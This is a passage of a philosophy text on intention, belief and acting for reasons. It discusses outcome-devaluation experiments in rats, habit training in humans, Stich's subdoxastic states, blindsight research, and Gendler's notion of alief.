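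Wright extends the argument to intentions. He thinks an intention to avoid eating a food, like a belief that the food is poisonous, can show itself in many ways. He thinks the view that it shows itself only in not eating the food confuses carrying out an intention with showing that one has it. A man who intends to avoid peanuts may question the waiter, bring his own lunch, or choose a dish that he wrongly believes is free of them. Choosing that dish does not carry out his intention, but it shows that he has it as clearly as the other actions do. According to Wright, an intention differs from a mere disposition because the person can make misguided attempts to fulfil it, think of different ways to fulfil it, and change course.

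By this standard, the radio man who looks for the key to the lounge has an intention, and so would a radio man who was fooled by a dummy radio. The poisoned rat, as Evans describes it, does not have an intention.

### Spoiling the food

Psychologists have tested rats for a more modest flexibility than using poison against someone. A hungry rat may press a lever because it has learned that pressing produces food and it wants the food. Psychologists call this *goal-directed action*. The pressing may instead be a *habit*, triggered simply by the sight of the lever because earlier rewards strengthened the connection between them. Goal-directed action and habit look the same as long as the rat likes the food.

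Experimenters therefore make the food unattractive, a procedure they call *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson reported the first result of this kind in 1981, and Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe what they did:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The experimenters then gave the rats pellets and injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill. In one group the illness went with eating the pellets. In a control group the pellets and the illness came apart.
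3. The rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, and the experimenters counted how often they pressed it.

After several pairings with illness, the rats in the first group ate fewer pellets than the control rats. They also pressed the lever less.

The control group rules out illness alone as the cause of the drop in pressing. The lever has to deliver nothing, because otherwise the rats could learn during the test that pressing now brings an unpleasant pellet. So no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats seem to have pressed less because they had separately learned that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets had become unpleasant.

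These correspond to two conditions in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). The animal must know that the action leads to the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs and use that evaluation to decide whether to act. These conditions closely resemble the belief and the pro attitude in Davidson's account of acting for a reason.

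The rats in this experiment are very like Evans's rat, since they too avoid a food that made them ill. But their aversion also leads them to stop pressing the lever for it, which depends on what they have learned about the lever. Their flexibility is still limited, since refusing the pellets and leaving the lever alone are both ways of avoiding something unpleasant, which Evans would count as one project.

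Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each test, they could drink either that flavour or a different one for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for.

### Information the rat has not yet tasted

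Illness does not always reduce a rat's lever pressing straight away. In experiments from the early 1990s, thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution in a single session and then became ill. Only the rats that tasted the sucrose again before the test pressed less. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to *incentive learning*. On their account, the illness leaves a latent association with sucrose, but the rat learns that sucrose has become unpleasant only when it next tastes some.

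Robert Rescorla then found that rats could reduce their responding without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this depended on how close the response was to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and press a lever in a fixed order, with half pulling first and half pressing first. After one session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sucrose. The next day the rats had half an hour with the lever and chain but no sucrose. Those that had received lithium chloride right after the session performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

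In a follow-up experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it made them perform the first action less but did not affect the second.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the rat's experience of the value of the sucrose controls the earlier action. They attribute the change in the later action to a Pavlovian process, in which signals of food directly strengthen or weaken nearby responses. So a drop in responding after devaluation does not always show that the animal has evaluated the outcome.

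Until it tastes the sucrose again, the rat is in an isolated state of the kind that interested Evans. It carries information connecting sucrose with illness, which affects what it does when sucrose is close but not its lever pressing. By contrast, a woman who learns that a restaurant's soup made her ill can stop booking tables there without tasting the soup again.

### From action to habit

Adams reported in 1982 that longer training can remove the effect of devaluation. Rats with enough practice keep pressing the lever at the usual rate for pellets they would refuse to eat. Psychologists take such pressing to be a habit, triggered by the lever or the surroundings and no longer affected by the value of the food.

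The amount of practice this takes varies widely. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that about 360 pairings of a press with a pellet can be enough when rats can press throughout a session. He and his colleagues then made pellets available only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings, the rats still pressed less once the pellets became unattractive. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, although individual animals varied.

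Dickinson had already argued in 1985 that what mattered was whether the rat experienced a connection between pressing and food, rather than the amount of training. Early in training, the rat gets more food when it presses more. After long practice, it presses so regularly that it no longer experiences this connection, and it then stops acting on it.

Bouton suggests instead that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing once it can predict the reward. In his experiment, rats earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. When he and his colleagues arranged for rats to earn at least one pellet during every tone, while keeping the total number of pairings the same, the rats did form a habit. A simple version of Dickinson's account has trouble explaining this result, because rats that press and earn food only during the tone should keep experiencing the connection between pressing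 and food. But Bouton's account has an exception, because when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not every trial brought food.

Habits are also reversible. Bouton reports that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a rat's pressing depend on the value of the food again. He concludes that habit learning suppresses goal-directed control without erasing it. If so, a rat that presses out of habit may still have the information that pressing produces pellets, even though that information no longer affects its pressing.

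### Training people into habits

Psychologists have had much more trouble producing the same change in people. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained sixteen people for one day and fifteen for three days to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain abstract images. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

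De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had 6 training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so there was no longer any point in pressing the pedal for that wrist. The students with longer training were no more likely to keep pressing it.

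Two of the five experiments closely followed Tricomi's.

| | Average presses, one day's training | Average presses, three days' training | Evidence against an effect of training (Bayes factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replication | 1,897 | 8,642 | 3.96 |
| Second replication | 2,105 | 11,407 | 3.71 |

A Bayes factor of about 4 means that the results are about four times as likely if training makes no difference as if it does, which is moderate evidence. In both replications, people in both groups cut back on the snack they had just filled up on. De Wit and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in the original study. Its participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack. The one-day group therefore heard this on the day of the test, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier.

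Other teams have also since failed to find the effect, including one led by Eva Pool that tested people at several sites. But Pool's team noticed that most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation, and suggested that they had formed habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, and may have been saving it for later.

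To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Of their 107 participants, 71 now clearly changed their behaviour: 40 of the 52 with longer training, but only 31 of the 55 with less. If practice produces habits, one would expect the opposite pattern. The people who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant.

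Evans's point about belief applies to these experiments too. When someone keeps pressing a key, her behaviour shows a habit only if we are right about what she wants and what she thinks the key does. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, found that mistakes about what participants think are common. Their participants learned which pictures led to which outcomes and scored 93 per cent on a test of this at the start, but only 79 per cent after six days of practice. Someone who has forgotten which outcome a picture leads to may respond to it even though she no longer wants that outcome.

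Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did find an effect of longer training. They gave people a phone game to play whenever they liked. Each visit cost a little gold, which was worth real money, and about one visit in three won more. On the third day for some players and the tenth for others, a message said that the warehouse was full, so further visits that day could only lose gold. According to the statistical model, players with short training then made about 12 per cent as many visits as the day before, while the two groups with longer training made about 23 and 28 per cent as many. Longer training therefore weakened the effect of devaluation, but even players with longer training gave up most of their visits. A separate score for how much each player adapted showed no difference between short and long training.

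Habits may be easier to detect when people have to act fast. In another experiment, Rafei and colleagues trained people for six days to give particular responses to pictures, then swapped the correct responses for some of the pictures. People often gave the old response if they had less than half a second to prepare, but did so much less often if they had longer. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern, in which extra practice biased responses made in the first second or so but hardly affected slower ones. In these tasks, a well-practised response seems to compete with a person's knowledge of what she should now do, and she usually acts on that knowledge if she has time to use it.

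But time pressure did not have the same clear effect when Rafei and colleagues devalued an outcome and people only had to withhold a response. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) also did not detect habits in people with the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward.

How automatic an action feels is a poor guide to whether it is a habit in this sense. In de Wit and colleagues' second replication, people with three days' training were more likely to report that they pressed "without having to consciously remember to", but they were just as quick to cut back on a snack they no longer wanted.

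### Does the rat have a reason to press?

A rat that presses the lever less after devaluation meets most of the conditions a dispositional theorist would set for desire. It is disposed to do what its information indicates will get it food. It is less clear whether that information amounts to a belief. Shea (2008) treats a quick and strong response to devaluation as the mark of goal-directed control, but says it is a separate question how far this kind of control uses concepts in humans. A rat might represent the pellet and its value in a form it could use for feeding and very little else.

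Even if the rat has a desire and a belief, it may not act for a reason. *Two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes fitting one's actions to a purpose, which infants, dogs and rats can all do, from acting for reasons. On this view, devaluation experiments show only that rats act purposively. Smithies and Weiss require less, since they accept that a hungry animal has a reason to look for food. But they would not accept sensitivity to devaluation as enough, because the radio man also responds to drawbacks and they deny that he has any reason.

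If rats have feelings about food, the rat that has been ill but has not tasted sucrose again will be disgusted by its next taste, though the prospect of sucrose doesn't yet put it off. On their theory, it therefore seems to have no subjective reason to stop pressing the lever, since nothing available to it counts against the sucrose. It does have an objective reason to stop, and a keeper who knew about the injection and cared about the rat would have a reason to give it something else to drink.

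Habits raise a different problem. A rat that keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse has no apparent reason to press, like Nora when she reaches for the light switch. But most habits are useful. A driver who fastens her seat belt without thinking has the same excellent reason to fasten it that she would have if she had thought about it. Likewise, if two hungry rats press for pellets that they both enjoy, one out of habit and one to get the pellets, any reason that one has to press is a reason for the other too. The value of the pellets explains only the second rat's pressing, and an experimenter can tell the two apart only by spoiling the pellets.

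## Grammar rules and blindsight

A rat that fell ill after drinking sucrose, and has not tasted it since, carries information that affects some of its actions but not others. People carry information like this too, and some of it helps produce their beliefs, although they can't report it or reason with it. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called the states that carry it *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. He thought they differ from beliefs in two ways, and philosophers still disagree about which difference matters.

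### Stich's three examples

An English speaker who is given a few examples of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences can soon sort new ones. If she hears "the dog that the cat chased it ran away", she believes at once that it is ungrammatical, but she may not know how she can tell. Stich suggests that the system she uses to process language stores information about English grammar, and that this information helps cause her belief.

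Depth perception is similar. Bela Julesz showed people two identical patterns of random black and white dots, one to each eye, and they saw no depth. When he moved part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to be in front of or behind the rest. Something in the viewers must have registered the small mismatch between the two eyes' images, but they could report only that some dots looked nearer.

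Stich's third example comes from E. H. Hess, who showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl. Her pupils were larger in one, and the men regularly found her more attractive in that one. They couldn't say why, and generally couldn't point to any difference between the photographs.

Stich thinks it intuitively clear that none of these states is a belief, and he explains the intuition by saying that beliefs are consciously accessible and inferentially integrated. A cooperative adult who believes that the shop is shut will say so if asked. Speakers can't report the rules of their grammar in this way, and Stich notes that linguists would have a much easier job if they could. He makes an exception for repressed beliefs, which would be accessible if some psychological mechanism were not blocking them.

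The photographs are a harder case, because a man might notice the pupils if someone told him to compare them. Stich answers that asking about the pupils leads the man to form a new belief, whereas asking a woman for her mother's maiden name brings to mind something she believed all along. Suppose the man had already noticed that the girl's earlobes were larger in the photograph where her pupils were larger. If he had also believed that her pupils were larger, he might have concluded that several of her features were. He is unlikely to conclude this until he notices the pupils, which suggests that he didn't already have the belief about them.

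### Nora and Chomsky

Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can help lead to almost any other. Subdoxastic states lead only to a narrow range of beliefs.

Suppose that Nora's language system stores a certain rule of English, p. She reads an article that convinces her that if p is correct, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Nora doesn't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, although this follows from p and what she has just read, and she relies on p whenever she speaks. A linguist who believes p and reads the same article will probably draw the conclusion straight away, and would do so even if she were wrong about p. Her language system stores the rule too, but she draws the conclusion because she believes p.

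Stich doubts that speakers store grammar as a list of rules, and assumes they do only to keep the example simple. His point holds for any information that a speaker uses only to understand sentences and judge whether they are grammatical. Like the poisoned rat's information in Evans's example, such information has too few uses to count as a belief, though Stich is mainly concerned with inference and Evans with action.

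Gilbert Harman had argued in *Thought* (1973) for a view that rules out this distinction. We use cues such as overlapping surfaces and changes in texture to work out how far away things are. Harman thought it natural to call this inference, and he traced it back to the stimulation of the retina. Since the perceiver uses these stimulations as one uses beliefs in inference, he concluded that there was some reason to say she believes them.

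Stich agrees that inference may well go that deep, but he rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in it. He also answers the suspicion that he and Harman are merely using the word "belief" differently. If we called all these states beliefs, he replies, we would need a new word for the ones that people can report and reason with freely.

Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver believes. She can't believe that her retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinas. Harman suggested that the content of these states might be impossible to put into words. Stich thinks this concedes that they are quite different from ordinary beliefs. On his own view, we can say exactly what information the state carries, for example that a dot lies slightly further towards the nose on one retina than on the other, but the perceiver doesn't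 believe it.

### When access and integration come apart

Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, but he didn't know what it was. Declan Smithies thinks that only access is essential to belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, on The Brains Blog, he considers a linguist whose mistaken theory of her own language leads her to believe that p is false, while her language system uses p. We wouldn't criticise her as irrational for this, but we would if she also believed p. Smithies changes the Chomsky example to find out what explains the difference.

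In one version, Nora has access to p but can't reason with it. If she considers whether p is correct, she judges that it is. She also believes that if p is correct, Chomsky is mistaken, yet she has no tendency to infer that he is. Smithies says this seems irrational, because she is committed to the conclusion. If she is committed to it, she must believe p, even though that belief is isolated from her others.

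In the other version, Nora can reason with p but has no access to it. She infers that Chomsky is mistaken, although she isn't disposed to judge that p is correct when she considers it. Smithies finds this irrational too because, from her own point of view, she shouldn't draw that conclusion. So her state doesn't commit her to anything, and he concludes that it is not a belief.

| | Nora judges that p when she considers it | Nora reasons from p | Smithies's verdict |
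|---|---|---|---|
| The linguist's kind of belief | Yes | Yes | A belief |
| Access without integration | Yes | No | A belief, and she is irrational not to draw the conclusion |
| Integration without access | No | Yes | Not a belief, and she is irrational to draw the conclusion |
| An ordinary speaker's grammar | No | No | Not a belief, and she has done nothing irrational |

On Smithies's view, to believe something is simply to be disposed to judge, consciously, that it is so when one considers the matter.

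The best defence of integration comes from Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*. She objects that Smithies doesn't say why Nora, in the first version, fails to draw the conclusion. Perhaps a brain injury stops her. Then she seems less than fully rational, but her state may still be integrated in the sense that matters, since it would lead to the conclusion if nothing were in the way. Or perhaps human minds are built so that states of this kind never combine with beliefs. Then it is much less clear that she is irrational, because Malmgren doubts that rationality can require us to do what we couldn't do without rebuilding our minds. Neither reading gives us a clear case of an isolated state that is still a belief.

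Malmgren says the same about a real example from Smithies. People with Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife, but often draw few of the conclusions one would expect. Malmgren thinks some impairment is probably blocking the normal inferences.

Her reply treats integration the way Stich treated access when he made room for repressed beliefs. In both cases, a state counts as a belief if it would behave like one without the obstruction. This is risky unless we can tell independently what counts as an obstruction. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, reports a similar worry from Martin Davies. If repressed beliefs are beliefs that are blocked, someone could say that our access to grammar is blocked too, and that grammar is therefore unconscious belief. Davies proposed a further test of whether the person has the concepts needed to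 think the thought. Most speakers lack the technical concepts in which linguists state the rules. Skidelsky doubts that this test draws a sharp line either.

Malmgren's objection is weaker against the other version, in which Nora reasons from a rule that she wouldn't accept if she considered it. That version still suggests that a belief must be accessible, but it doesn't show that access is enough. Malmgren finds it very implausible that someone could believe something without any tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence. She is drawn to a hybrid view on which belief requires certain dispositions and a good number of others. The two Chomsky cases fit this view at least as well as they fit Smithies's.

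### What people with blindsight can do

Nora's grammar rarely bears on what she has reason to do, but information about where things are does. Some people have such information without being able to say so. Damage to the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, can leave a person apparently blind in part of her visual field. Some people with this damage say they see nothing there, yet do well when an experimenter asks them to guess where things are. Psychologists call this *blindsight*.

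Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied one of the first blindsight patients, D.B., in the 1970s. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes their experiments. When D.B. guessed where a light had flashed by moving his eyes there, his guesses matched its position only weakly. When he pointed with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O, and horizontal lines from vertical ones, well above chance. Later tests suggested that he was detecting the slant of lines rather than shapes. For example, he couldn't tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

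Psychologists have studied G.Y. more than any other blindsight patient. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed most of the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts on his right. Phillips's *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* collects G.Y.'s results. In some conditions he could say which way something was moving almost without error. In another experiment, he had to say in which of two short intervals a black circle had flashed. When he knew where to expect the circle, he was right 98 per cent of the time at one location and 97 per cent at another, but he reported being aware of it on fewer than two-thirds of those trials.

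T.N. lost his visual cortex on both sides after two strokes. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) report in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* that he walked the length of a long corridor and skilfully avoided the barriers they had put in it. According to Scientific American's *Blind man "sees," cruising through obstacle course without a hitch*, the barriers included boxes and chairs, and he didn't bump into any of them.

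These abilities seem much less useful outside the laboratory. The standard illustration is the psychologist Anthony Marcel's remark that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water on his blind side, although such patients can't see shapes well enough to pick out a glass anyway. *Unconscious knowledge* treats T.N.'s walk as more striking than guessing, because nobody prompted him at each barrier. But T.N. did not come to rely on this ability. Years after his strokes, according to *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction*, he still used a stick to find obstacles and needed someone to guide him when he walked.

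G.Y. also had trouble using his information flexibly. In one experiment, a striped patch appeared in the upper or lower part of his blind field. When the patch was clear, he chose its actual location 64 per cent of the time when asked where it was, and 62 per cent of the time when asked where it was *not*. The information influenced his answers, but he didn't adapt his use of it to the task.

### Is some conscious vision left?

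Most researchers take blindsight to show that people can use visual information without any awareness of it. Phillips argues instead that people with blindsight have conscious vision so poor and strange that they don't report it as seeing.

Phillips relies on *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes how well a person can pick up a signal from how strong the signal must be before they report it. A father listening through a thick wall for a crying baby may hear something so faint that he wouldn't say the baby was crying. If he had to choose which of two minutes had the crying in it, he might still choose correctly, because he would only have to compare them. He hears the baby consciously but is cautious about saying so. Phillips thinks people with blindsight are cautious in the same way.

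This would explain why their reports change with the question. When Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth told G.Y. to press a button whenever he *saw* a white light, he hardly ever pressed it for lights on his blind side. When they told him to press it whenever he was *aware* of something, he pressed it for lights across large parts of that side. He has described moving things there as "black on black", like a mouse under a blanket. It would also explain why he failed when asked to say where the striped patch was not. Phillips suggests that G.Y. chose the stronger signal as usual and switched to the opposite answer only when he was confident that he had seen the patch, which he seldom was.

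Other researchers gave patients more ways to answer than "seen" and "not seen". In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard and colleagues used a four-point scale that included an answer for a weak glimpse of something unrecognisable. Their patient, G.R., had reported no awareness when she could only say yes or no. With the scale, she seemed to do better than chance only when she had some vague experience. A second patient, S.L., also did no better than chance when she reported no experience. In the motion task in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, she was right on about 53 per cent of those trials, where guessing would give 50. But she did no better on that task when she reported a brief glimpse, so that result is weak evidence about whether awareness helps. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* reports a close link between awareness and accuracy in another patient,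 S.T.

G.Y.'s results mostly follow the same pattern, with some exceptions. In an experiment by Semir Zeki and Dominic ffytche, he reported no awareness in several blocks of fifty trials but still did better than chance in them. Phillips puts this down to unusual caution, perhaps because G.Y. was bored. Phillips's opponents can reply that performing above chance while reporting no awareness is what they mean by blindsight.

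They also have evidence that is hard to explain by caution. If a single signal produces all of a patient's answers, he should be equally sensitive to it whether he chooses between two intervals or says whether something is there, once we allow for the difference between the tasks. With stationary targets, G.Y. seemed more sensitive when choosing between intervals, though this gap disappeared with moving targets. *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa 2015) reports a similar gap in monkeys with comparable damage. Phillips answers that G.Y.'s standard for saying yes may have varied from trial to trial, which would make him look less sensitive than he was.

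Michel and Lau defend the more usual view in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* They and others suggest that a person may experience nothing until a signal reaches a certain strength, so weaker signals would be unconscious and not just unreported. These possibilities are hard to tell apart experimentally. In *Better Methods Won't Achieve Consensus*, Phillips says that improved methods will not settle the matter until the two sides agree on how sensitivity and caution relate to consciousness.

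If Phillips is right, actual patients have weak conscious evidence about what is on their blind side, and this evidence might give them weak reasons from the start. Philosophers who want to ask what wholly unconscious information can do therefore have to stipulate that the patient has no experience of anything on that side.

### Before she knows that her guesses are good

Suppose that a woman with no experience at all on her blind side arrives for her first test. A spot flashes there in one of two intervals, and she finds herself slightly inclined to say "the first". She may as well say it, since she has nothing to lose by answering. The experimenter then offers her a bet that wins her £10 if she is right and loses her £20 if wrong. As far as she can tell, she has an even chance, so the bet would lose her £5 on average. In fact people like her are right nine times in ten, so it would gain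 her £7 on average.

A friend who knew this would advise her to bet, so she has an objective reason to do so. It is harder to say whether she has a subjective reason. Smithies would say that she has none, because the information in her visual system doesn't justify her in believing that the spot came first. Miyazono, in *Actual Blindsighters and Stipulated Blindsighters*, sets out his argument:

1. People with blindsight don't form beliefs about the blind area directly from unconscious information. They withhold belief.
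2. They are no less rational for that.
3. If the information justified such beliefs directly, they would be less than fully rational to withhold them.
4. So the information doesn't justify such beliefs directly.

Miyazono objects that the first two premises are about real patients, while the third is about imaginary ones who have no conscious vision and no opinion about how reliable their guesses are. Real patients may withhold belief because they think they are blind on that side and that their guesses are worthless. If so, the information might give them some justification, which this opinion cancels. A patient without the opinion might believe what her visual system indicates.

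Ned Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) distinguishes *phenomenal consciousness*, which is experience, from *access consciousness*, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the rational control of action. Block includes the word "rational" to exclude guessing. On the usual view, people with blindsight lack both kinds of consciousness on the blind side, so we can't tell from them which kind a person needs to act for reasons. Block therefore imagines a *super-blindsighter*, who has access to what is on his blind side without visually experiencing it. He has learned to prompt himself, so that the thought that there is an X on his blind side just comes to him, much as the answer to a puzzle might. He can report this thought, reason from it and plan around it.

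The super-blindsighter has a belief about the X by either of Stich's marks. But Smithies argues in The Brains Blog's *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* that this belief is unjustified until the super-blindsighter learns that he is reliable. Smithies compares him to a hospital patient who wakes from an operation without knowing that a surgeon has put a detector in her brain. A doctor holds up some fingers behind her head, and she feels moved to say "three". Smithies thinks she has no justification for believing there are three, however reliable the device is.

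Many philosophers hold that a reliable process can justify a belief whether or not the person knows that it is reliable. Berger argues in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role* that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for perception to provide evidence. Smithies replies that on such views the super-blindsighter could be justified in believing "there is an X there, and I have no justification for believing it", which does sound absurd. Eric Thomson suggested that the super-blindsighter might say, more humbly, that there is an X there but that he doesn't know whether he is justified in thinking so. Smithies regards this as irrational too, but it is much less obviously so, since people often trust a memory without being able to say what entitles them to.

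The same disagreement arises about reasons for action. The reflective access constraint implies that the woman has no subjective reason to take the bet, because nothing she could find by reflection supports it. Phillips suggests otherwise, in response to Fred Dretske. Dretske had defined awareness of a thing partly by whether information about it is available to the person "as a reason (justification)" for what she chooses to do, and had denied that people with blindsight have information available in this way. Phillips points out that they use the information to make voluntary choices, and takes this as strong evidence that it gives them reasons, even if they wouldn't mention those reasons when asked. But a choice can be voluntary without every influence on it being a reason. The woman chooses to answer, and the flash explains why she says "the first", but as far as she is concerned she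 might as well have said "the second".

G.Y. once bet on his answers. He detected a target correctly 70 per cent of the time but made the better bet only 48 per cent of the time. His information therefore seems to have given him no reason to bet. Phillips warns, however, that G.Y. may just have disliked the risk of losing. G.Y. was also a very experienced subject by then, so we can't infer from his bets what a newcomer has reason to do.

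### Learning that the guesses are good

After a hundred trials, the experimenter shows the woman that she has been right ninety times. When she next feels inclined to say "the first", she can infer from this inclination and her record that the spot probably came first. She knows about the inclination by introspection and about her record from the experimenter. Her conclusion is an ordinary belief, and together with her wish for £10 it gives her a subjective reason to bet.

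Smithies holds that the unconscious information is still not part of the blindsighted subject's evidence. It causes her inclination and explains why she is so often right, but she treats the inclination as she might a tip from a friend who is good at picking horses. She could have the same reason without knowing anything about how her visual system works.

Jessie Munton asked Smithies about a super-blindsighter who comes to have a distinctive feeling whenever he is right. On The Brains Blog, Smithies answers that a feeling of confidence can't justify a belief without support from a track record, because the person may have no good grounds for feeling confident. He and Weiss are less strict about desire. They hold that feeling attracted to something gives a person a reason to pursue it without further support. They need to explain why confidence requires justification and attraction does not.

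The woman learns about her guesses from external evidence, as Quinn's man might learn that he turns on radios. Her record, unlike his, shows that her guesses match the facts, so it gives her a reason to rely on them. If she has money at stake and the experimenter wishes her well, he has a reason to show her the scores before she decides whether to bet.

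## The frightened visitor on a glass walkway

People with blindsight feel inclined to give answers that are better than they have any reason to expect. Some visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, by contrast, feel a strong inclination that they know is misguided. The Skywalk, which opened in 2007, is a glass horseshoe that extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. A newspaper reporter saw one woman there gripping the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent middle.

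Suppose this woman sincerely says the walkway is perfectly safe. She would bet on it, and she lets her children run ahead of her, but she still trembles and backs away. Something in her responds to the drop as if she might fall, and philosophers disagree about whether it is a belief.

### Gendler's account

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, holds that the visitor believes she is safe but has an *alief* to the contrary. An alief combines a representation of something, a feeling, and a readiness to move in a certain way, which tend to become active together. The visitor's alief consists of the look of a cliff edge, fear, and a tensing of the muscles to retreat. Her own and her ancestors' experience has linked these three, so the sight of the drop sets them all off, whatever she believes about the glass. An alief readies an action directly, without the desire that a belief needs to lead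 to action.

Gendler rejects several simpler explanations of the visitor's hesitation. The visitor isn't pretending, and she isn't deceiving herself, since she readily says that the glass will hold. If she had forgotten about the glass, she would do something more dramatic than hesitate. Gendler also denies that she has any doubt, arguing that nobody with even a slight doubt would step out over such a drop. That seems too strong, since people jump out of aeroplanes with parachutes they know occasionally fail. But the same mismatch between belief and behaviour occurs where nothing is at risk. Gendler once left her wallet in Connecticut and had to borrow cash from a friend in Baltimore. While thanking him and explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in.

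The philosopher H. H. Price had earlier described what he called *half-belief*. A man steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but if he is about to miss a train, he walks under it without a qualm. Price thought people give up a half-belief when enough is at stake. Gendler replies that the visitor can't give up her fear this way. If her child were in danger at the far end of a glass bridge, she would cross it, but she would shudder all the way. She could stop the fear by closing her eyes, and crossing often might weaken it, but learning more about the glass would do little.

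### Sugar labelled as poison

Gendler relies heavily on experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin. In one from 1986, participants watched someone pour sugar from a commercial packet into two clean bottles. They then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide, poison". Most were more reluctant to drink sugar water made from the bottle with the cyanide label, as Rozin, Grant and colleagues (2007) recall in *Head versus heart*.

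A follow-up by Rozin, Markwith and Ross, *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, makes it less likely that the label simply led people to imagine poison. One bottle was labelled "sucrose, table sugar" and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones preceded by the word "not". The experimenter stirred half a spoonful from each bottle into a separate cup of red Kool-Aid. People were still somewhat reluctant to drink from the "not poison" cup, though less so than in the original experiment. Gendler argues that they neither believed nor imagined that this cup contained poison, since the label prompted them to imagine the reverse. The word "cyanide" set off the alief, and adding "not" did little to prevent it.

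The participants' reluctance might instead have been a habitual response to an odd label, in which case they did take in the "not". People don't normally write "not poison" on a bottle of sugar, and someone who found such a bottle in a kitchen would be right to wonder about it. The participants had no reason to be suspicious, because they had seen the sugar go in and had stuck the label on themselves, but they could still have reacted out of habit.

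Rozin and colleagues later tested whether reluctance of this kind persists when money is involved. They asked 152 people waiting for jury service in Philadelphia to imagine wearing a sweater for three hours, alone in a room. In one question, a convicted murderer had worn the sweater for a day. In the other, nobody had worn it, but the label inside the neck read "convicted murderer". Both sweaters had been thoroughly washed. The table gives the percentage of people whose answers showed no reluctance.

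| What people had to do | Murderer wore the sweater | "Convicted murderer" on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Rate how unpleasant wearing it would be | 17% | 24% |
| Choose between it and an ordinary new sweater | 13% | 15% |
| Say how much they would pay not to wear it | 66% | 69% |

Rozin and colleagues conclude that thinking about money makes people more rational. Alternatively, many of those who would pay nothing may have found the sweater slightly unpleasant and thought that avoiding it wasn't worth a dollar. Either way, their reluctance was weak, more like Price's half-belief about ladders than terror on the Skywalk.

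### A second belief

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum argues that a cluster of associations alone can't explain the poison experiments. People who hold a warm cup of coffee tend to be friendlier in general, not toward the cup in particular. If the cyanide label only brought to mind cyanide, danger and avoidance, one after another, people should likewise have become nervous in general. Instead they avoided one bottle and its contents, and did not fear the window or the experimenter. Mandelbaum infers that they had a thought with the structure of a sentence, something like "that is cyanide", which can be true or false.

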